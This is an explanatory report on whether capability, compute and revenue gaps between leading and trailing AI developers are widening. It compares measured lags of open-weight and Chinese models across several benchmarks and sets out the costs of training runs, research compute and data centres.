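# Why the gaps between AI developers might widen: training costs, private synthetic data and self-improving systems

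## What divergence among AI developers means

A general-purpose AI model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or operating a computer. A developer is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose models, and the frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time. Some developers trail the frontier by months. Divergence means that the gap between them and the developers at the frontier grows. If it does, fewer organisations will control the most capable systems, everyone else will wait longer for similar ones, or both.

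### The developers

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a data page from a research institute that tracks the industry, "a handful of companies and research labs" build the most powerful systems. Five American developers probably have the most computing power. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, Google's lab Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta makes Muse. The fifth is SpaceX, which trains the Grok models. It acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

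The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models), Alibaba and MiniMax. Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer. Amazon (2026) introduced its own model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Ergo, Mistral Large 4 and the latest Kimi and GLM models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. The five big American developers mostly keep their best models on their own or rented machines and sell access to them.

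The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a developer whose best model is weaker is a follower. Who leads can depend on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model in late November 2026 on one widely used index that combines many tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Developers also have models they haven't released, but outsiders can usually compare only the released ones.

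### How a model is made

Modern models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them. When the network makes a mistake on an example, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the mistake less likely.

The work begins long before the final training run, which produces the finished model. A developer tries ideas in small experiments, checks whether they still work at a larger scale, and trains some models that it never releases. It also prepares data, including synthetic data, which AI models generate, filter or grade. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, and less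 than half at MiniMax and Zhipu. Much of the rest was spent on finding out what works, which a rival may be able to learn for less.

The next step is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what follows at each point in an enormous body of text and other material. This gives it broad knowledge but makes it a poor assistant, so the developer goes on to post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and an algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Many of those tasks are training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic check. One environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests that pass only when the model has repaired it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write,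 recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, while earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining.

IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that, according to Musk, Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and was undergoing reinforcement learning. Musk also said that engineers had spent considerable time cleaning its fine-tuning data. He did not expect the model to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

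After training a model, the developer serves it to users, and every answer takes more computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computation in 2025 for research and training and half for serving users. Chips that are serving users cannot run experiments at the same time, though customers' payments help the developer rent more chips.

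Compute means both this computing work and the stock of chips that does it. Since developers use different chips, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a common Nvidia chip, by comparing the peak number of simple arithmetic operations each chip can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

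### Gaps in inputs, capability and revenue

Developers differ in the resources they put into their models, in what the models can do, and in what they earn, and these differences are easy to confuse. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that people keep describing China as catching up partly because they mistake resources for useful capabilities, even though evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones.

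The main inputs are chips, money and data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly three times the roughly 0.6 million used by SpaceX's AI division. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, according to the Chinese business news site Huxiu (*DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间*, 2026). But American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. The United States has also tightened its rules on Chinese customers renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Zhipu delayed releases because it lacked access to chips. A Chinese developer could therefore close some of the gap in money while its gap in chips grew. Data is the hardest input to compare, because developers seldom disclose what they hold.

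A capability gap is the difference between two developers' best models on one measure at one date. Which developer is ahead can depend on the measure. In the scores Amazon published alongside Ergo, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 77.9 to 75.2 on a test of software engineering, but loses by 35.7 to 70.2 on a test of scientific computing work.

Revenue gaps can be far wider than capability gaps. Huxiu puts the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The same article describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as close to the frontier on evaluations.

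The gaps in compute and capability can also move separately. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes open-weight models whose training compute has fallen further behind the frontier while their lag in capability has stayed roughly constant. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by how efficiently a developer's methods and data turn it into capability, can help explain how this happens. In a hypothetical case, a leader has five times a follower's compute and their methods are equally efficient, so the gap in effective compute is also five to one. Later the leader has ten times the compute, but the follower's methods have become four times as efficient as the leader's. Although the compute gap has doubled, the gap in effective compute has halved to two and a half to one, and the capability gap should narrow with it.

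### An exact definition

Developers diverge when a gap between them grows over time. Anyone claiming divergence therefore has to specify which developers they are comparing, on what measure, and over what period. A wide gap that stays constant does not count. For example, a follower that was a year behind the leader in 2024 and is still a year behind now has not diverged, if the gap is measured in time.

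Whether the gap is widening also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio, since the two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If OpenAI starts at 10 units and Anthropic at 4, roughly the proportion between their 2025 cloud bills in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a year later they are at 30 and 16. The ratio has fallen from 2.5 to about 1.9, while the difference has grown from 6 to 14. The ratio is usually the better guide for compute, because further steps in capability have tended to require multiplying compute, and adding a fixed amount helps less and less.

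### A constant lag with a growing gap

A gap between models can take the form of points on a test, or of time. The time lag is how long after the leader a follower reaches the same level of capability. Suppose a follower always arrives four months later, which is about the average lag that Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models in the first months of 2026. If $C(t)$ is the leader's score at time $t$ and $L$ is the lag, the follower's score is $C(t-L)$, and the capability gap is

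$$C(t) - C(t-L).$$

When progress is steady, this is simply the speed of progress multiplied by the lag.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* measures progress on the institute's own index, which combines many tests. It gives a rate of 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering, and 14 points a year for the frontier since reasoning models appeared. Now suppose progress speeds up, with the leader gaining 6 points a year until it scores 100 and 14 points a year after that.

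| Months after the speed-up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 4 months |
| 2 | 102.3 | 99.0 | 3.3 | 4 months |
| 4 | 104.7 | 100.0 | 4.7 | 4 months |
| 12 | 114.0 | 109.3 | 4.7 | 4 months |

For the first four months, the leader advances at the new speed while the follower is still moving at the old one, so the gap widens. Then the follower speeds up too, and the gap settles at more than twice its original size. If progress kept accelerating, the gap would keep growing even though the lag stayed at four months. The gap could widen even if the follower shortened its lag. At 14 points a year, a three-month lag leaves a gap of 3.5 points, compared with the original 2.

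So the two developers have diverged in points but not in time. The lag is more useful for judging how soon an ability will become widely available, and the capability gap for judging what only the leader can do today. The gap in points is only as meaningful as the scale, since five points near the top may represent more or less than five points lower down. The lag avoids that problem, but nobody can know it for certain until the follower reaches the same level.

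### Divergence and concentration

Concentration is the share of the whole that a few firms hold. If five developers each had a fifth of the world's AI compute and their models were equally good, the industry would be highly concentrated but there would be no divergence. Divergence is also possible without concentration, since one of a hundred small developers could pull further ahead in capability each month while holding a tiny share of the world's compute.

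The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic could narrow even as both pull away from other developers, so the two gaps need separate treatment. Epoch AI estimates that the pair used 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and both have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. If they began with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years, leaving compute more concentrated. But Anthropic has also been catching up with OpenAI. A winner-take-most outcome, in which one developer keeps most of the capability lead or most of the revenue, would also require one firm to pull ahead of its nearest rivals.

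### Three arguments for divergence

Three arguments support the prediction that leaders will pull away, but for each there is an opposing force that helps followers. According to Epoch AI, these forces narrow a gap only if they help followers more than they help the leader. If both gain equally from the same technique, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

The first argument for divergence assumes that the cost of the compute needed to stay at the frontier rises faster than most followers' budgets, and that the best models attract the revenue and investment that pay for the next ones. The leader can then outspend its followers by more in each generation. Spillover, where one developer uses knowledge that another paid for, works against this divergence by letting a follower skip some of the experiments that the leader had to run.

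Private synthetic data could separate developers even if their budgets were equal. This assumes that progress depends more and more on synthetic data and training environments, that making good ones takes a strong model, and that a developer can keep both the material and the method of making it secret. Distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) works against this separation, because a follower with access to the leader's model can train on its answers without seeing the data behind them.

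The last argument is that a small lead would grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces their more capable successors. This would happen if (1) AI can speed up AI research, (2) the developer with the best model and the most compute to run it gets the largest speed-up, and (3) the resulting improvements speed up research again by enough to keep the process going. Epoch AI notes that this faster research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed fixed. Diminishing returns work against the leader, because each improvement takes more effort once researchers have used up the easy ideas, and the leader reaches the hard ones first.

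## How large the gaps are and how they are measured

According to estimates published in 2026, the best open-weight models are two to eight months behind the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. Much of that range comes from differences in how the gap is measured. In spring 2026, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on one scale and eight on another.

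The gap between open and closed models is nearly the same as the gap between China and the United States, because the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. Chinese developers keep some models closed, but these have not been clearly better than China's open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 when Epoch AI compared them in May.

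### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and none stays useful for long. Today's models get nearly everything right on the tests of 2023, while the models of 2023 would fail almost everything on today's. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with this by estimating two things together from a large table of scores: how capable each model is, and how hard each benchmark is. The method is a relative of item response theory, which psychologists use to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

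$$\sigma\big(a_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores at once, so two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. On the current scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150 points.

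The four-month average lag of open models comes from this index. Epoch AI compared the best open model with the best closed one for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and found that the open model scored 8 points lower on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

Those two results look inconsistent because, at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take about seven months. OpenAI itself took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

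The explanation is a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. An open model counts as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. In April, for instance, Kimi K2.6 had a best estimate of 151.6, against 153.7 for GPT-5.2, which was four months older. But their plausible ranges overlapped, from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and from 150.9 to 161.2 for GPT-5.2, so Kimi could meet the 5 percent threshold despite its lower best estimate.

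If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. That is close enough to seven, since leaders advance in jumps and an interval of 7 to 11 points corresponds to six to nine and a half months. Six months is therefore the better central estimate, and four is nearer to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

### Two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. It matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart by yaroslavvb, compares the release date of each leading open model with that of the earliest closed model with the same score, and this was the smallest gap on the chart. DeepSeek's own results also implied a lag of about two months. The US government's Center for AI Standards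 and Innovation tested the model too and put it eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI fits a statistical model much like Epoch AI's, but to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance, but if V4 Pro's chance is already 97 percent, GPT-5.5 can add less than 3 percentage points.

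A benchmark understates the difference between two models when both score near its maximum. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, both models score at least 96 percent and are never more than 3 points apart. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, GPT-5.5 leads by 79 percent to 46. A simple average over many tests with near-maximum scores would make the models look almost equal.

Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that if the tasks are public, a developer can build training environments that closely resemble them. The model's score then improves more than its ability to do the work the test is meant to measure. Private tasks are harder to tune for. In PortBench, one of CAISI's private benchmarks, a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different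 programming language and hidden tests check the result.

The same pattern appeared in June with the next leading open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Zhipu rated its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and overall about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

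| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 81.0 | 5.7 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | Public | 21.4 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | Private | 41.7 | 78.0 | 36.3 |

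The gap is widest on the private test, but it is also wide on ExploitBench, which is public, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Both tests involve long, difficult tasks on which even the leaders have room to improve.

CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the answer, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also provides independent support. It compared trends on entirely separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. GLM-5.2 fits that ratio, with a lag of 3.4 months on yaroslavvb's chart and about six months according to CAISI.

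Poor hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap. Testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep private test tasks secret, and some hosts may run the models badly, which could inflate the gap. But CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores.

Some of the disagreement is only about which date to count from. In its comparison with GPT-5, CAISI counts from the day GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI counts from the last day the matched model was still in the lead. If a model led for three months, a follower that exactly matches it will be three months further behind by CAISI's method than by Epoch AI's.

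Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October 2026, which made the effect of test selection unusually easy to see. In version 5, private tasks or hidden answers carry 60 percent of the weight, and long practical tasks count for more than before. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12 with the change, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The models themselves had not changed. Points on the two versions are not exactly equivalent, but the switch alone could not have turned a near tie into a clear lead unless the old tests had missed some difference between the models.

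### Kimi K3 and preference votes

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, prompted the year's strongest claims that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cited Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 there, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

Votes of this kind can miss a large gap on difficult work. If two models answer nine questions in ten equally well, votes on those questions split evenly. If only the stronger model can answer the tenth, and it wins every vote there, it still wins just 55 percent of all votes, a lead of about 35 points on the usual rating scale. Voters may also be unable to tell which answer to a hard question is right, which would make the measured gap even smaller.

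Government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models in hacking ability. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.) In 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack, running code of its choice on the target, while the American models reached it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached between step 28 and 29. These results were preliminary and came from a few tests, and the American models ran without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face.

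Arena was at least partly right, though. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports on a fully private test of office work, in which models produce files such as spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of input files. Kimi K3 came second with 1,543 points, just behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574 and far ahead of Opus 4.8 with 1,347. So open models can also do well on private tests. Kimi K3 was near the frontier at office work but well behind it at hacking, so a single estimate of its lag would not describe both.

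*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, selected and published, but ranked below Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. Carefully chosen tests can also mislead. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on tests they chose themselves, yet they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable, but largely to benchmarks being poor stand-ins for real work.

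Results on the newest coding tests are similarly uneven. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a command line. FrontierCode 2.0 is stricter because the people who maintain real software projects judge whether they would accept a model's changes. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on that test, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent, one of Google's Gemini 4 models 25.7 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5. ITHome notes that the gap was much wider outside everyday coding. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63.

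That agrees with a prediction from Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expected open models to stay close in coding because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. He also argues against averaging benchmarks, since an average can hide one test on which a model does much worse.

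### Release dates and unreleased models

After a follower releases a model, its measured lag grows each day until it releases a better one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, tracked this lag using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which places models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further than the best Chinese one.

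Epoch AI's daily average includes these waiting periods, but charts of lags at release leave them out, which is another reason those charts look more favourable to followers.

A developer may also have a capability before it releases the model's weights. Artificial Analysis had already tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The weights' release date shows when anyone can download a given capability, but the date of first use is a fairer measure of the gap between Moonshot and Anthropic.

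Leaders hold finished models back for longer than followers do. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, counting from mid-February 2026, when Anthropic may have finished training its related model Mythos. If a leader always waits 114 days and a follower releases at once, a 93-day gap between their releases means a gap of 207 days, or nearly seven months, between the dates they finished training.

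This makes the gap larger at every date, but it changes the trend only if the delay changes. In these two examples the delay got shorter, which would make followers seem to have caught up less than they really have, but two examples are weak evidence.

### Which gaps have widened and which have narrowed

The gap between the leading American developers has shrunk since 2023. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release, and that the longest lead since has lasted a little over three months. In April 2026, shortly before GPT-5.5 came out, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were within half a point of one another, and Meta's new Muse Spark was about 1.5 points below the best of them. All these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

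For open models, whether the gap has widened or narrowed depends on the starting date. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag at release peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the ECI, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The later estimate is slightly larger, at four months and 8 points, but its confidence interval still includes 7 points. Short-term swings also affect an average over five months more than one over nearly three years. The ECI figures are therefore weak evidence that the gap widened and fairly good evidence that it didn't close.

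Lambert interpreted the record similarly in February 2026. He described a steady gap of about six months and thought a gap of six to nine months was most likely in the future. He was surprised that followers had kept so close, given how much more the leading American developers could spend.

Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about developers that are behind. They divide the history of language models into the eras of early large models, reasoning models and models that work as agents. In each era, one developer jumps ahead and others work out how it was done. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

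Three eras provide only three data points, and the last one depends on which model is chosen as the start of the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and open models needed six months to pass GPT-5.2. More importantly, the time open models take to match the first model of an era doesn't measure how far they are behind the current leader. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

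Another estimate uses time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a Mozilla analysis that puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones on this measure. Mozilla estimates that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, though none of the other measures points to that.

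Measurements also differ on whether the gap is widening. CAISI's May 2026 chart showed the American and Chinese trends diverging, while the Artificial Analysis index showed them roughly parallel, as The Decoder observed. CAISI's next assessment weakened the case for a widening gap because it found GLM-5.2 about six months behind, compared with eight months for V4 Pro.

UK AISI found that open models' lag in hacking ability had fallen from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of the ECI built from hacking tests. This result doesn't suggest that the gap has narrowed further, but the two sets of tests differ too much to prove that it has widened.

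| Gap | Measure | Earlier | Later | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between leaders | Longest time one model led the ECI | About a year (from March 2023) | Just over three months (since GPT-4's lead) | Narrower |
| Open to closed | Lag at release, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) | Narrower |
| Open to closed | Average ECI lag | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Steady or slightly wider |
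| Open to closed, hacking | UK AISI's tests | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (July 2026) | Narrower |
| Best open model to leader | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5 | 12 points (October 2026) | 18 points (late November 2026) | Wider |

The last row is the clearest sign that the gap has widened since the summer. In the late November standings given by Tom's Hardware, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. Tom's Hardware expects the Chinese lag to grow to as much as nine months. But this comparison covers about a month, during which Anthropic released a new model and Moonshot did not, and the gap has many times widened after a leader's release and then shrunk after a follower's. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged by 64 days at release, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 in July and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The next leading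 Chinese release will be a better test of the nine-month forecast than the scores in the weeks before it.

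## What it costs to train a frontier model

The cost of training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, depends on what the figure covers. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run used up about $40 million worth of hardware and electricity, that including earlier experiments and failed attempts raises the hardware cost to $90 million, and that buying the hardware outright would have cost $800 million.

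A company's total compute bill also includes the cost of serving users. People often quote one of these costs as if it were another, which can make a follower's costs look far lower than they are.

| Cost | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Chip time and power for the run that produces the released model | $40 million for GPT-4 |
| Research compute | Final runs, experiments, data generation and unreleased models | $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024 |
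| Company compute bill | Research compute plus serving users | $16 billion at OpenAI in 2025 |
| Data centre | Chips, buildings and power equipment, paid for up front | $38 billion for one gigawatt |

### The final run

Chips last for years and a training run lasts for months, so charging the whole price of the chips to one run would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues charge only for the value the chips lose during the run, a method called amortisation. They assume that chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money, at a rate that leaves a year-old chip worth 72 percent of its price. If a chip cost $P$ and came out $t$ years before the run began, its value at the start is

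$$V = P \times 10^{-0.14t},$$

and a run that uses $H$ chip-hours costs approximately

$$V \times \frac{H}{8760} \times 0.14\ln 10,$$

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and the last factor, about 0.32, is the yearly rate of loss.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips that came out a year earlier at $30,000 each, including their share of the servers and network. Each chip is now worth about $21,700. The run uses 21.6 million chip-hours and costs about $17 million in depreciation, plus electricity. Buying the chips cost $300 million. The developer can use them for its next model, so most of that money isn't lost, but someone had to pay it before the run could start.

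A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the public price of renting a chip. Cottier and colleagues found that this gives figures about twice as high on average, probably because big developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. Both methods give similar growth rates, however. Among 41 models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released, the amortised cost grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 (90 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), compared with 2.5 times a year using rental prices. If growth continues at 2.4 times a year, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

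Often outsiders don't know the chip-hours either, and have to work from an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the training took. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars with

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per chip-hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}.$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size on the H800, the version of Nvidia's H100 that DeepSeek used, would take 4.5 million chip-hours and cost $9 million. At 15 percent and $3, it would cost $22 million, and at 35 percent and $1.50, under $5 million. All of these values are within the range that Denain and Wu consider plausible for pretraining, so the cost would be very uncertain even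 if the count of operations were exact.

### Research compute

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Company accounts suggest a higher multiple. When MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated costs of the final training runs for the models each company released a quarter later.

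| Developer | Research compute over one year | Share spent on final runs | Research compute as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | About 10 |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | About 8 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | About 4 |

The multiples differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the compute that went into one particular model, whereas the company figures also include basic research and unreleased models. The company figures are the better guide to the cost of competing, because nobody knows beforehand which experiments will lead to the next model.

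Researchers cost a lot too. Cottier and colleagues estimate that staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29 to 49 percent of development costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 percent and energy only 2 to 6 percent. The staff figures involve a good deal of guesswork, because for most of these models Cottier and colleagues started from the list of contributors and assumed that a typical one had spent about a fifth of their time on the project.

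Compute makes up a larger share of costs in more recent accounts, though these cover whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users. That leaves less than a third for staff and everything else. Staff made up about 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 23 percent of Zhipu's.

### The company's bill and the price of a data centre

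Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock-market listing, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving customers, at most another $640 million to free use of Claude, and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The share spent on serving customers had fallen to 27 percent, from as much as 44 percent a year earlier.

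Spending then rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) supports that estimate. It reports that compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, higher than a year before, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting spending in the first half leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter.

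Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns many chips, so neither has to pay the full price of a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives an estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

Epoch AI converts the purchase price into equal annual payments that would cover the purchase and a normal return to investors over the equipment's life. Each payment is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and networks, and 13 percent for buildings. Including running costs, the total is about $8.5 billion a year for one gigawatt. It rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The annual cost depends far more on how long chips remain useful than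 on the price of electricity.

Renting spreads this cost over time, but the developer still has to commit to it. By the time of its amended filing, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Many of the contracts require minimum payments whether or not Anthropic uses the chips.

### How fast the costs are growing

Epoch AI's current trends are steeper than the one Cottier and colleagues found. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, and the cost of training about 3.5 times a year. The difference between those rates comes from better chips. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 1.49 times as much performance each year. A developer that wants 5 times the compute therefore needs

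$$\frac{5}{1.49} \approx 3.4$$

times the money, which is close to the measured 3.5. The small difference is unsurprising, since the trends cover different periods.

If training costs multiply by 2.4 each year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, they will reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027. If they multiply by 3.5, they will reach nearly $5 billion. The older sample goes back to 2016 and includes systems that play games or make images, so the newer trend is probably the better guide to language models. However, Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, which makes the newer trend less reliable.

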